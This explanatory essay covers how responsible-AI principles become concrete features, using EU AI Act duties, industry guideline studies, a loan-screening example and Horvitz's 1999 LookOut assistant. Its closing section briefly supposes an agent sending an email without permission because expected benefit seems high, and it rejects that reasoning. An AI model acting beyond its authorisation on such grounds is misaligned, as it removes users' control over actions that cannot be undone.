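# From design principles for responsible AI to working interactive systems

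## What design principles ask for, and what it takes to build one

Responsible AI is the effort to build and use artificial intelligence in ways that respect values such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Much of that effort has gone into writing design principles. These are general statements of what an AI system should be like, such as "be transparent" or "keep the user in control", and they leave open how to build it. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) cites one count of more than 80 published sets of principles and another of more than 600 non-binding rules.

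A programmer who has read all 600 still has to decide what goes on the screen. Researchers and product teams have been making such decisions since the late 1990s, in software ranging from an email assistant to a tool for clinicians, and they have measured very different things to judge the results.

### Ethics statements, guidelines and laws

Ethics statements are the most general of the texts that set out principles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions endorse them. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build and run AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". That covers telling people when they are dealing with AI, giving them a general understanding of what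 it can and can't do, explaining its outputs "where feasible and useful", and helping people challenge an output that harms them. The OECD concedes in its rationale that transparency "carries multiple meanings". It also qualifies the principle quite heavily, noting that transparency generally does not extend to source code or datasets, and that explanations may reduce accuracy or privacy, or add expense.

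Guidelines for human-AI interaction are closer to product design than general principles are, because they recommend how a system should behave towards its user. They are still independent of any one product. Microsoft, Google and Apple each released a set in May or June 2019. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 113 from Google and 59 from Apple. A typical one is "Make clear why the system did what it did". Others, such as "Commit to fairness", are no more specific than an ethics statement, and Wright and colleagues call many of them "aspirational rather than practical".

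IBM researchers later wrote a set for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, give six principles with four strategies under each. One strategy is to make uncertainty visible. Another is to show the source materials behind an output. (The naming is loose across this literature: a "strategy" at IBM is roughly a "guideline" at Microsoft.)

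Unlike both of these, laws are binding. The EU's AI Act has a transparency rule for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses with serious consequences for people. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must make them transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The article lists in some detail what the instructions for use must contain, but it specifies the required degree of transparency only with the words "sufficiently" and "appropriate".

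The Act also covers user control, which is the ability to steer, correct, stop or undo what a system does in a way that changes its behaviour. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The effect on behaviour can easily be missing in practice. For example, a button that records an employee's disagreement gives no control if the system carries on as before. Undoing matters most with an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools on a user's behalf, because the agent may already have sent the email or changed the file by the time the user objects.

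### Four steps from a principle to evidence

Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to screen loan applications. Applicants send in a form, payslips and bank statements. The tool extracts the figures, estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, and recommends that the bank approve or refuse. A loan officer makes the final decision. Getting from "be transparent" to evidence that this tool's transparency does any good takes four steps:

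1. The principle: the tool should be transparent.
2. A requirement for this one product, which names a person and something that person must be able to know or do. For instance: an applicant whom the bank refuses can learn the main reasons, in time to correct a mistake in the file.
3. A feature, together with the model capability it needs. The feature is a refusal letter with a list of reasons. The capability is some method for working out which facts in the file pulled the estimate down.
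4. A measured effect. Do applicants who get this letter find and correct more mistakes than applicants who get a letter without reasons?

Designers make most of the real choices in the second step. "Transparent" could equally have led to a requirement about the loan officer or an auditor, and each would have resulted in a different product.

The third step produces what designers call an instantiation, a concrete feature of a working system that is meant to carry out the principle. The letter template is by far the easier half to build, but it will print a list of reasons whether or not they had anything to do with the recommendation. Teams often build this step first as a prototype, a provisional working system for testing a design.

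The fourth step requires comparing the same work with and without the feature, which is easily confused with other kinds of testing. For example, Weisz and colleagues asked 18 design practitioners to examine nine commercial applications, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, for about an hour each. The practitioners looked for examples of the principles and rated how clear and relevant the principles were. This is a sensible way to find out whether designers understand the advice, but testing whether people work better with an application that follows it requires users and tasks.

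### Five ways to make a loan tool transparent

The bank could satisfy the word "transparency" in at least five ways, and they have surprisingly little in common as engineering.

The easiest to build is a notice that the bank uses AI, and EU law will require one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, but not an assistant that only helps applicants fill in the form. Under the Commission's *Article 26* text, a deployer that uses a high-risk system of this kind to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it does. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. An amending law, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.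 A notice needs only a sentence of text and a reliable record of which applications went through the tool, and no model capability. The bank can test it by asking applicants afterwards whether a computer system played a part in the decision. If most of them don't know, the notice has failed.

Article 13 requires documentation in the form of instructions for the bank. These must cover the tool's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Writing the instructions takes less work than measuring the accuracy they report. Someone first has to test the tool, for each group, on past applications with known results. Those results are incomplete, because the bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid but never finds out whether the people it refused would have. A fair test of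 the documentation would be to give it to loan officers and ask them to identify the new applications on which the tool is likely to be unreliable.

Reasons for a decision are the version with the longest legal history. In the United States, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, interprets its lending rules to mean that a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for denying an application, though no specific number of them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes examples from the legislative history of 1976: short residence in the area, a recent change of employment, finances that are already over-extended. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, as an archived post, CFPB's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, points out. So a letter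 can name a recent job change and leave the applicant guessing how long to stay in the new job. (The regulator also issued a circular in 2022 on credit decisions that rest on complex algorithms, but CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list records its withdrawal in May 2025.)

European law requires a different kind of explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* text gives people a right, in certain cases, to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A list of factors would cover only part of that, because it wouldn't show the applicant whether the officer looked at the file or just clicked through.

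How hard it is to produce true reasons depends on the model. Some credit models are simple scorecards that add up points for each fact about the applicant, and the reasons are the facts on which the applicant lost the most points. When a model's inputs interact in complicated ways, the team needs an additional method to estimate how much each fact contributed, and different methods can rank the same facts differently. The team can check a reason by changing that fact, running the application again and seeing whether the model's estimate changes. This tests whether the reason is true of the model, but the team needs a second test, with applicants, to find out whether they can use it.

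A confidence score shows the loan officer how likely the tool's recommendation is to be right. It is only worth showing if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the recommendations marked "90% sure" turn out to be correct. Checking this requires many old loans, and the missing information about refused applicants again makes it harder. Under one of the guidelines that Wright and colleagues collected, designers choose whether to show confidence as a category, a list of alternatives or a number. The choice matters because even a perfectly calibrated number doesn't help an officer who treats 70% and 95% alike. The score should be judged by whether officers look harder at the low-confidence applications and correct more of the tool's mistakes there.

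Finally, the tool could link each figure to its source, so that an officer who doubts the stated income can click and see the payslip. The software then has to track where every value came from through each stage of processing, which is difficult to add afterwards. Evaluators can check by hand whether the links lead to the right line of the right document. To find out whether the links help, they could plant some wrong figures and count how many officers catch with and without the links. A link can show whether the income figure is correct, but not whether the tool gave income a sensible weight.

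### Five levels of measurement

The tests above measure quite different things, from what an applicant remembers to how many errors an officer catches. Product teams often measure none of them. Sadek and colleagues observe that companies tend to fall back on technical figures such as system performance or click-through rates, because those are easy to count, and that clicks may reflect engagement without capturing users' well-being. For a feature that is supposed to help people at work, there are five levels at which one could look for an effect, ordered from the user's impressions to the purpose of the work:

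1. Opinions. These are self-report measures, meaning ratings or opinions that the user gives, such as perceived control or trust. The loan officer rates the explanations 6 out of 7 for clarity.
2. Understanding. The question here is whether the user's mental model, the person's own picture of how the system works, leads to correct predictions. Shown a new application, can the officer say what the tool will recommend?
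3. Behaviour during the task, such as how often the officer opens the sources or overrides a recommendation. The behaviour that designers usually hope for is appropriate reliance: accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
4. Workflow outcomes, which are measured results of the work itself: time per application, errors, rework, the quality of the decisions.
5. End outcomes, the results that the work exists to bring about. For a lender that might mean that people who can repay get loans, and that people don't end up with debts they can't carry.

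A good result at one level may not carry over to the next, because something new can go wrong at each transition.

An officer can find an explanation clear and still be wrong about what it means, because people rate fluent explanations highly whether or not they describe the model accurately. Understanding doesn't guarantee action either. An officer may know that the tool does badly on self-employed applicants and still accept its recommendations without checking them at the end of a long day. The AI Act calls this general tendency automation bias, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but awareness is only a form of understanding, so it doesn't guarantee that they will act on it.

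Similar user behaviour can lead to different workflow outcomes. Suppose the tool's recommendation is right for 80 out of 100 applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions. A second officer, keen to exercise independent judgement, overrides 20 recommendations more or less at random. On average, 16 of those were right and 4 were wrong, so this officer makes 68 correct decisions, fewer than if they had never overridden the tool. A third officer overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations and makes 100 correct decisions. The second and third officers have the same override rate, so reporting only that rate would hide the difference in their accuracy. The third officer may also have needed twice as long, which is another workflow outcome.

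End outcomes are harder to measure than they seem. Evaluators who count errors in loan decisions usually have to compare each decision with the bank's policy or a second officer's opinion, and applying a poor policy more accurately won't help borrowers much. Repayment takes years to observe, and it depends on jobs and interest rates as well as on what the bank did.

The levels can also move in opposite directions. Weisz and colleagues recommend friction, which means slowing users down at key decisions so they think before accepting an output. With such a feature, a loan officer might be less satisfied and process fewer applications but make better decisions. A team that looked only at ratings or only at speed would remove it.

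Measurements at the lower levels are still worth having because they are cheap and quick and help with diagnosis. If the letters with reasons don't lead to more corrected files, the bank will want to know whether applicants misunderstood the reasons, or understood them but found replying too much trouble.

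## Why principles stay abstract in practice

Turning "be transparent" into a requirement for a particular product takes time, and it has to be somebody's job. It would be easier if a company could publish good principles and count on its engineers to make better decisions after reading them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested something close to this idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

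The code in their experiment comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, and covers software in general, not AI specifically. Sadek and colleagues cite the result as if it concerned a responsible AI code, which makes it sound more relevant than it is. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, answered a questionnaire in the role of new lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or answering that they were unsure.

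The professionals with the code and those without it did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the 11 dilemmas. On some dilemmas, most people in both groups gave the same answer, which left little room for a difference. For example, 41 of the 49 professionals with the code and 47 of the 56 without it would rather stay late at the office than copy data to a personal hard drive. Other dilemmas divided people much more. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an inspection. Twenty-one professionals with the code and 21 without it said they would write such software.

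This is one fairly small study, with about 50 professionals in each group, and it could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to a general appeal. In other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical choices among people with a code, while others found no effect. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that handing engineers a document will be enough.

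In a more encouraging side finding, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software. A concrete case may be easier to remember than a rule, though students who follow that sort of news may have been more cautious to begin with.

### Five obstacles

Sadek and colleagues set out to explain why published principles for responsible AI have had so little effect. They searched two academic databases and the web, and collected 13 limitations of the principles from the 466 results. They dropped any limitation that appeared in fewer than ten sources or lacked a clear definition, which left five. The list therefore reflects the most common complaints in writing on the subject. It is a reasonable guide to the causes, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters.

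The most familiar complaint about AI principles is that their wording is abstract. The bodies that write them have different aims and want to cover every present and future use of AI, so they settle on statements that nobody could object to. Sadek and colleagues give an example from Microsoft: "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Suppose a bank applies this to a loan tool, and 60% of applicants in one group meet its bar for creditworthiness, compared with 40% in another. The bank can hold everyone to the same bar or approve the same share of each group, but it can't do both, and people defend each as fair. The principle doesn't settle which to choose, so the decision falls to whoever writes the code, who probably has no training in making it.

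Choosing between values would be difficult even if the wording were precise. Privacy can limit transparency, because an informative account of how a model learned may reveal things about the people in its training data. There is no agreed ranking of principles to settle such conflicts. Sadek and colleagues suspect that companies usually settle them in whichever way disrupts the business least. Their example is Meta, which lists "Transparency & Control" among its principles. Giving users full control over their feeds could reduce the time they spend on the app, and therefore the number of advertisements they see. Meta offered a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?", which gave users an explanation but no explicit way to avoid topics that kept them scrolling when they would rather have stopped.

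Success is also hard to measure. A team can quantify some kinds of fairness, but it is much less clear how to quantify inclusiveness. Companies do measure how fast employees deliver and how well the model performs, and responsible AI work can make both worse. An engineer who spends two weeks checking the loan tool's errors for each group of applicants looks less productive by those measures.

Another obstacle is the fragmented pipeline, in which separate people and teams each make one part of an AI system. Suppose the loan tool learned to read payslips from examples typed up by a contractor's freelancers, who often misread payslips from abroad. The tool would then underestimate some applicants' incomes, and the engineers might never find out why. Sadek and colleagues point out that companies often can't trace or contact such workers, let alone train them. Further along the pipeline, engineers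 tend to see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as someone else's job. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, likewise lists modularity, the habit of building systems from separate parts, as one of four common barriers, along with organisational culture, the power to act and the belief that technology is neutral. Some large companies have central responsible AI teams, but according to Sadek and colleagues, these usually sit outside the development process, so product teams can ignore their advice about as easily as the principles themselves.

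Accountability is also weak. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* observes that even companies with published principles seldom define who must carry them out. Without such a person, most of the pressure to apply the principles comes from outside. In a global survey that Sadek and colleagues cite, AI practitioners favoured the same two principles, privacy and cybersecurity, for twelve very different uses of AI. Both were already backed by law. One would expect more variation, since privacy surely matters more in a tool that handles children's mental health records than in one that reads public LinkedIn profiles.

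A common remedy is the impact assessment, a questionnaire about a system's possible effects on society. But the company being assessed generally decides how much the assessment covers, whom to consult and who may read the result.

Clearer guidelines would remove only the first of these obstacles. They would do little to help an engineer who has no time to follow them.

### When designers specify and engineers build

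A more practical difficulty is how software teams divide their work. In conventional development, designers find out what users need and write a specification, and engineers build what it describes. This division, called separation of concerns, works well for an ordinary to-do list app because a designer can draw every screen in advance and an engineer can build them all without interviewing users.

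Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, argue that AI breaks this arrangement. Their example is a to-do list that creates tasks automatically from the user's email. Somebody has to decide which sentences count as tasks, collect emails from people who write in different ways, and choose what happens when the model's confidence is low. All of this affects the user, yet much of it takes place in the training data and the model, where designers don't normally work and the engineers who do don't normally study users.

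Subramonyam and colleagues collected 280 recommendations from industry guidelines, including those of Microsoft, Google and Apple, and reduced them to 249 by removing or merging similar ones. Only 65 concerned the user interface, while 89 were about users' mental models, 61 about the AI model and 34 about its training data. A designer can't carry out most of this advice alone. The guidelines covered what a team should achieve, but not how designers and engineers could work together to achieve it.

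The researchers then interviewed 21 professionals from 14 organisations, who described failures in both directions between AI teams and designers. At one company, the AI team had finished a set of categories for media content before asking a designer where to put it in a voice assistant. The categories meant little to users, and fixing them required extensive rework on the model. Elsewhere, an engineer received a detailed design document and called it "garbage" because it bore no relation to how anyone could build the system. On a third team, designers invited themselves to the sessions for labelling the training data because nobody else had invited them.

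The teams that coped did so by breaking the rules that kept roles separate. In programming, an abstraction hides the inner details of one part of a system from people who work on another part. Subramonyam and colleagues use the term "leaky abstractions" for sketches, spreadsheets and half-finished prototypes that deliberately reveal some of those details. For a food recommendation feature, a data scientist wrote out the model's equations for a designer who wanted to tell users why they were seeing a restaurant. The designer needed to know how the model weighed possible reasons, such as past orders and items in the shopping cart.

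In another case, a requirement changed because of what the model could do. A designer asked for ten facial expressions that users could make to control an application. In testing, the engineers found that three of them were very hard to recognise reliably, but that two expressions not on the list worked well. They proposed replacing the three with these two. If nobody had been allowed to change the specification, three of the ten expressions would have been unreliable, and the designer wouldn't have been able to see why.

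These accounts come from people describing their own projects, and nobody compared the resulting products with those of teams that kept to the usual division. A "successful team" here is roughly one whose members thought things went well. But the basic argument doesn't depend much on this evidence, because whoever designs the loan tool's refusal letter still has to ask an engineer whether the model can supply true reasons.

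Putting principles into practice gets harder when a company buys its AI from someone else. A manager who worked with a third-party service described going through its raw output files and making up labels that users would understand. The company may have no engineer who can explain what the original labels meant.

### What teams did with a guidebook

Google's People + AI Guidebook is much fuller than a list of principles. It has chapters on topics such as user needs, explanations and errors, along with paired examples of good and bad designs, case studies, a glossary and a workshop kit. If abstract wording were the main problem, a document like this ought to solve it. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, interviewed 31 people who had used the guidebook, from 23 product teams in 14 organisations.

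Many of them used it to design products, looking up how to set users' expectations, explain outputs, collect feedback and handle errors, and most could recall it influencing a decision. The researchers had mainly expected to hear about design and were surprised by how much else people did with it. Several people had given talks from it, one of them to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few had turned its chapters into internal courses. Others used it to win arguments. A product manager explained that without principles, a discussion about a feature can come down to "everyone's personal preference or opinion". User researchers cited it to sceptical data scientists much as they would cite a literature review.

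In 11 of the 23 teams, people had also written their own resources and used the guidebook as a benchmark. They wanted examples from their own field, narrowly defined. A designer who worked on medical diagnosis, for instance, wanted examples from medical imaging. Another pointed out that even "show how confident the system is" means different things in similar products. A voice assistant should repeat back what it thinks the user said, whereas a text chatbot can display several options. This suggests that some abstraction is unavoidable. No publisher can write a version for every product, so each team will have to adapt even a good guidebook to its own.

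Participants used the chapter on data collection least, mostly because their models came already trained. Only three of the 20 participants not in lead roles had helped collect the initial training data. This fits what Subramonyam and colleagues found. Guidance about training data is of little use to designers who have no say over that data.

Participants also complained that the guidebook helped them improve an existing design but not decide what to build. One product manager recalled a data science team that was working to predict when a search would finish loading all its results, when user research showed that people cared only about the first three. A clear explanation of that prediction would satisfy quite a few guidelines, even though users didn't need the prediction. Some participants couldn't question what to build, because projects already included machine learning by the time they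 reached them.

Participants generally thought the guidebook had made their products better, citing things like adoption, satisfaction and task completion, but several said it was hard to measure what the guidance had contributed. The study can't settle whether it improved products either. Its sample leans towards enthusiasts, since everyone had chosen to use the guidebook and 16 of the 31 worked at Google, and it included no engineers or data scientists. Two of the researchers had also helped to develop industry guidelines of this kind. The study is good evidence of what people do with guidelines, which was its purpose.

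### Six years of studies inside companies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, give the broadest picture available. They looked for peer-reviewed studies, published from 2018 to August 2025, based on evidence from people working in industry. They started with 45 papers they knew, searched databases in computer science and other disciplines, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They read all 161 resulting studies without help from generative AI, and grouped the findings into themes.

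The review reports progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed it raised no such issues. Where fairness testing happened at all, it often followed a public scandal or depended on one determined employee. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found established procedures, specialised jobs and people using fairness toolkits (software that checks whether a model treats groups differently). At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance review.

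Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people in different years, so some of the trend may reflect whom the researchers recruited. At least one study avoids this problem because its author returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners as in 2020. They perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The change in awareness looks real, though it doesn't necessarily mean that practitioners behave differently.

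More than 100 of the papers describe interventions (policies, guidelines, checklists and software tools) that are too abstract to apply to real design and development work. One of these, a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that their organisations were still struggling to apply big technology companies' guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Standard fairness toolkits have a related limitation. Their designers had classification in mind, such as sorting applicants into "approve" and "refuse", so the toolkits offer little to a team that wants to know whether a chatbot is manipulating people emotionally.

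An even larger number, more than 120, report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Often, teams are understaffed, deadlines leave time only for superficial checks, and leaders resist anything that would delay a launch. These problems are worse at startups than at large companies, because startups put survival first and rarely have a dedicated team.

More than 120 papers find that people lack the training they need, including some whose job is responsible AI. The resulting mistakes can be basic. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although a model can often infer it from other columns. In another, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what they meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. More tools won't do much to prevent these mistakes and may make them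 worse, because a chart from a respectable toolkit looks convincing.

These are counts of papers and can't be read as shares of companies. Interviewers' questions about challenges will also have prompted participants to report them. The sample is heavily Western, with only nine studies including participants from Asia, and most of the studies look at predictive or traditional machine learning without focusing specifically on generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies that develop large general-purpose models. Some recent studies suggest that the work is harder there, as designers struggle to make a model transparent when they only partly understand what it can do.

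Researchers keep finding that principles are abstract, but most of the papers call for more specific interventions without offering one. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed an intervention for a particular application, field or stage of development. Several of those interventions came from working directly with practitioners, including Farsight, a tool that helps people identify possible harms while prototyping. Another was an impact assessment template whose makers worked with both developers and compliance specialists. Users praised it for fitting both the EU's rules and their own way of working.

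Even fewer papers tested anything under controlled conditions. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, surveys appeared in 28 and workshops in 26. Two ran controlled experiments. This literature therefore mostly covers the first of the five levels at which one could look for an effect, which is people's opinions and their own accounts of what they do. The review left out studies that involved only end users, so other studies may have tested whether a particular feature helps people. But there is almost no experimental evidence on which intervention gets a company to build that feature. Deng and colleagues want the field to spend less effort on cataloguing problems and more on building interventions and testing them in real workplaces, which seems reasonable given that over 100 papers make the same complaint.

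### What the EU AI Act turns into duties

Legislation addresses the accountability problem directly. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often cite the law, including laws that don't apply yet, when they want their managers to pay for responsible AI work. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act cover transparency and human oversight. Most ethics statements also include these principles, but the Act assigns each one to a particular company and describes what certain people must be able to do as a result.

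If the bank in the loan example bought its tool from a vendor, Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to describe the arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the vendor can build in an oversight measure, such as a button for overriding a recommendation, or specify one for the bank to carry out, such as having a second officer check large loans. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

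A product manager could draw up a list of features from Article 14, but not from "keep the user in control". Article 14 still leaves many design choices open. The duty to keep loan officers aware of automation bias, for example, could lead to a training course, an on-screen warning or a redesign of the whole task. The article also doesn't require the vendor to show that officers with an override button catch more mistakes than officers without one.

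As of December 2026, neither article is binding. The July postponement covers both, so they apply to uses such as credit scoring from December 2027. Much of the technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Slow progress on these standards was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, while one that uses another method has to demonstrate compliance itself.

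The prospect of a law can change behaviour before the law applies. Deng and colleagues find that companies have written policies, created roles and set aside money in anticipation of regulation. They also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up the right committees and documents but doesn't change its products. Legal scholars have described this in American firms' responses to anti-discrimination law. A bank could do the same with Article 14 by giving its officers a working override button but only ninety seconds per application, and requiring them to justify every override in writing.

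### Whether "gap" is the right word

Much of the research describes a gap between principles and practice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offers five explanations for the gap, including a divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools, and suggests closing it with a better kind of impact assessment. Researchers and companies have since produced many toolkits and frameworks to bridge the gap, but it remains.

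Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think that the metaphor of bridging a gap between principles and practices is partly to blame. It implies that the two are separate, that work moves only from principles to practices, and that both stay fixed. They did fieldwork with three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were actively revising both their principles and their practices. But people at these startups worked on principles and practices together, moved back and forth between them, and changed their values as circumstances changed.

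Much of the other evidence supports them on the last two points. The designer who asked for ten facial expressions revised the request after seeing what the model could do. The teams that wrote their own guidelines had to work out what "explain the output" should mean for a medical scan or a voice assistant, which went beyond applying Google's guidelines. Revising the facial expressions request was probably the best decision available, so it seems wrong to describe it as a failure to implement the specification, as a strict reading of the gap metaphor would.

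Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, extend the argument with 14 interviews about AI systems for combating human trafficking. A lack of commitment is unlikely to explain why principles stay abstract in this field, because nearly everyone in it wants to stop exploitation. They still disagree about what responsible action requires. Investigators may care most about detection and evidence, and organisations that support survivors about safety. Choices that look purely technical can hide this disagreement. For instance, some developers treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Whoever decides to use them as an indicator is making an ethical decision about whom the police will look at, possibly without noticing. Principles applied only when the system is ready for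 review come too late to guide that decision.

The claim about separation is harder to reconcile with the 161 studies. Three startups that are rewriting their principles are an especially likely place to find principles and practices mixed together, since the same few people may well be responsible for both. In a large company, the author of the principles and the engineer who trains the model may never meet. Sadek and colleagues describe central teams outside the development process, and Deng and colleagues cite recent interviews in which practitioners had trouble turning their own company's policies into daily engineering work, so the separation is real for them.

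The gap metaphor also has a moral use that Ruster and Davis's alternative could weaken. A team that changes a requirement after learning something can fairly say "Our values are still evolving," but a company that promised transparency and then gave nobody the time to build it might say the same. One way to tell them apart is to ask what changed and why. The team with the facial expressions could point to a test result. More than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe work that lost out to other priorities, and "gap" still seems a fair word for that.

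## LookOut: a 1999 email assistant that computed when to act, ask or stay silent

In 1999, two decades before Microsoft, Google and Apple released their guidelines, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out 12 principles for software that sometimes acts unasked. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. The paper, by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, also presented LookOut, a working system that followed the principles. LookOut read a user's email and offered to make calendar entries.

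At the time, some researchers wanted to build automated agents, while others thought effort was better spent on tools that people operate themselves. Horvitz wanted to combine the two. The agents of the day often misjudged what people wanted, acted at bad moments and gave users few chances to guide or correct them. Most of the 12 principles respond to one of these faults, and each is fairly easy to match to the part of LookOut that implements it.

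### From an open email to a calendar entry

LookOut ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. If a colleague wrote, "Can we grab lunch tomorrow?", LookOut searched the subject and text for a date and time. It counted from the day the colleague wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in a day-old email meant today. It also had built-in information about when people usually have lunch. LookOut then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and save.

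Many messages are vaguer than this. If LookOut couldn't identify a time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. This followed the principle of matching a service's precision to the system's uncertainty, or as Horvitz puts it, preferring "doing less" but doing it correctly. It also followed the principle of limiting the trouble wrong guesses cause, since a user who wanted a different day was already near the right part of the calendar.

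Another principle is that users should be able to start and stop the service quickly. An icon stayed on the screen so users could request help that LookOut hadn't offered. In one mode, an animated character spoke the offers aloud and listened for an answer, and a user could dismiss it by saying "go away" or closing the message. If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut had computed a higher probability that the user wanted help. Horvitz modeled this behavior on that of a courteous butler.

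For each new message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. Its developers trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example to learn from.

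Horvitz doesn't report how accurate these probabilities were. Half of the training messages were about scheduling, but the share is far smaller in most people's inboxes. Without a correction, a classifier trained on that mix could easily overestimate how often people want the calendar.

Even when LookOut guessed correctly that a user wanted help, its offer could come too early, while the user was still reading. Horvitz and colleagues therefore recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. Users waited longer on longer messages, up to a length beyond which the wait levelled off. By default, LookOut used this relationship between message length and waiting time to delay its offers. It could also learn the relationship from a particular user's habits, or wait for a fixed time that the user chose.

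### When acting beats doing nothing

Horvitz used a rule from decision theory to turn LookOut's probability into a decision. LookOut should act if the expected utility of acting is higher than that of doing nothing. Utility here is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good an outcome is for the user. There are four possible outcomes, and the numbers below are illustrative, not LookOut's own.

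| | The user wants the action | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Expected utility is the average of the two outcomes in a row, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting: 1.0 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- Doing nothing: 0.3 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*

The two are equal when 1.6*p* = 0.9, or *p* = 0.5625. LookOut should open the calendar if the probability that the user wants it is above about 56%, and otherwise leave the user alone.

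Compared with not acting, acting gains *b* = 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 when the user wants it and loses *c* = 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 when the user doesn't. Acting is better on average when *p* × *b* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*, so the threshold for *p* is *c* / (*b* + *c*). This depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*, so a designer only needs to judge how bad an unwanted action is compared with how good a wanted one is, rather than set all four numbers.

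Now suppose the designer adds an easy undo, which raises the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.6. With the same classifier, the loss *c* falls to 0.3, and the threshold falls to 0.3 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.3. At that threshold, users would reject seven out of ten actions, and the service would still be worthwhile under the rule. A team that can't make its model more accurate can sometimes get much the same benefit by making its mistakes easier to reverse.

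The utilities also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less harm on a large screen, where it covers less. When the user is in a hurry, missing wanted help is worse, so the threshold should fall.

### Asking first

LookOut could also ask. Asking is usually slightly worse than acting when the user wants the action, but much less annoying when the user doesn't. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 in the first case and 0.7 in the second (illustrative numbers again). Its expected utility is then 0.7 + 0.1*p*. With the original table, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78.

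With easy undo, the upper threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.33, which leaves hardly any probabilities at which asking is the best option. So a product that constantly asks permission may lack an easy undo. Today's agents often ask for approval before they act, and some of those actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone.

The arithmetic is troubling for such actions because a large enough expected benefit can justify almost anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) updates this approach with separate costs for interrupting, asking, acting wrongly and intruding on privacy, but it treats authorisation as a requirement that no benefit can outweigh. An agent without permission to send the email shouldn't send it, even if it is certain that the user would be pleased. This requirement seems right, though it hardly mattered for LookOut, whose worst mistake was to open a calendar the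 user didn't want.

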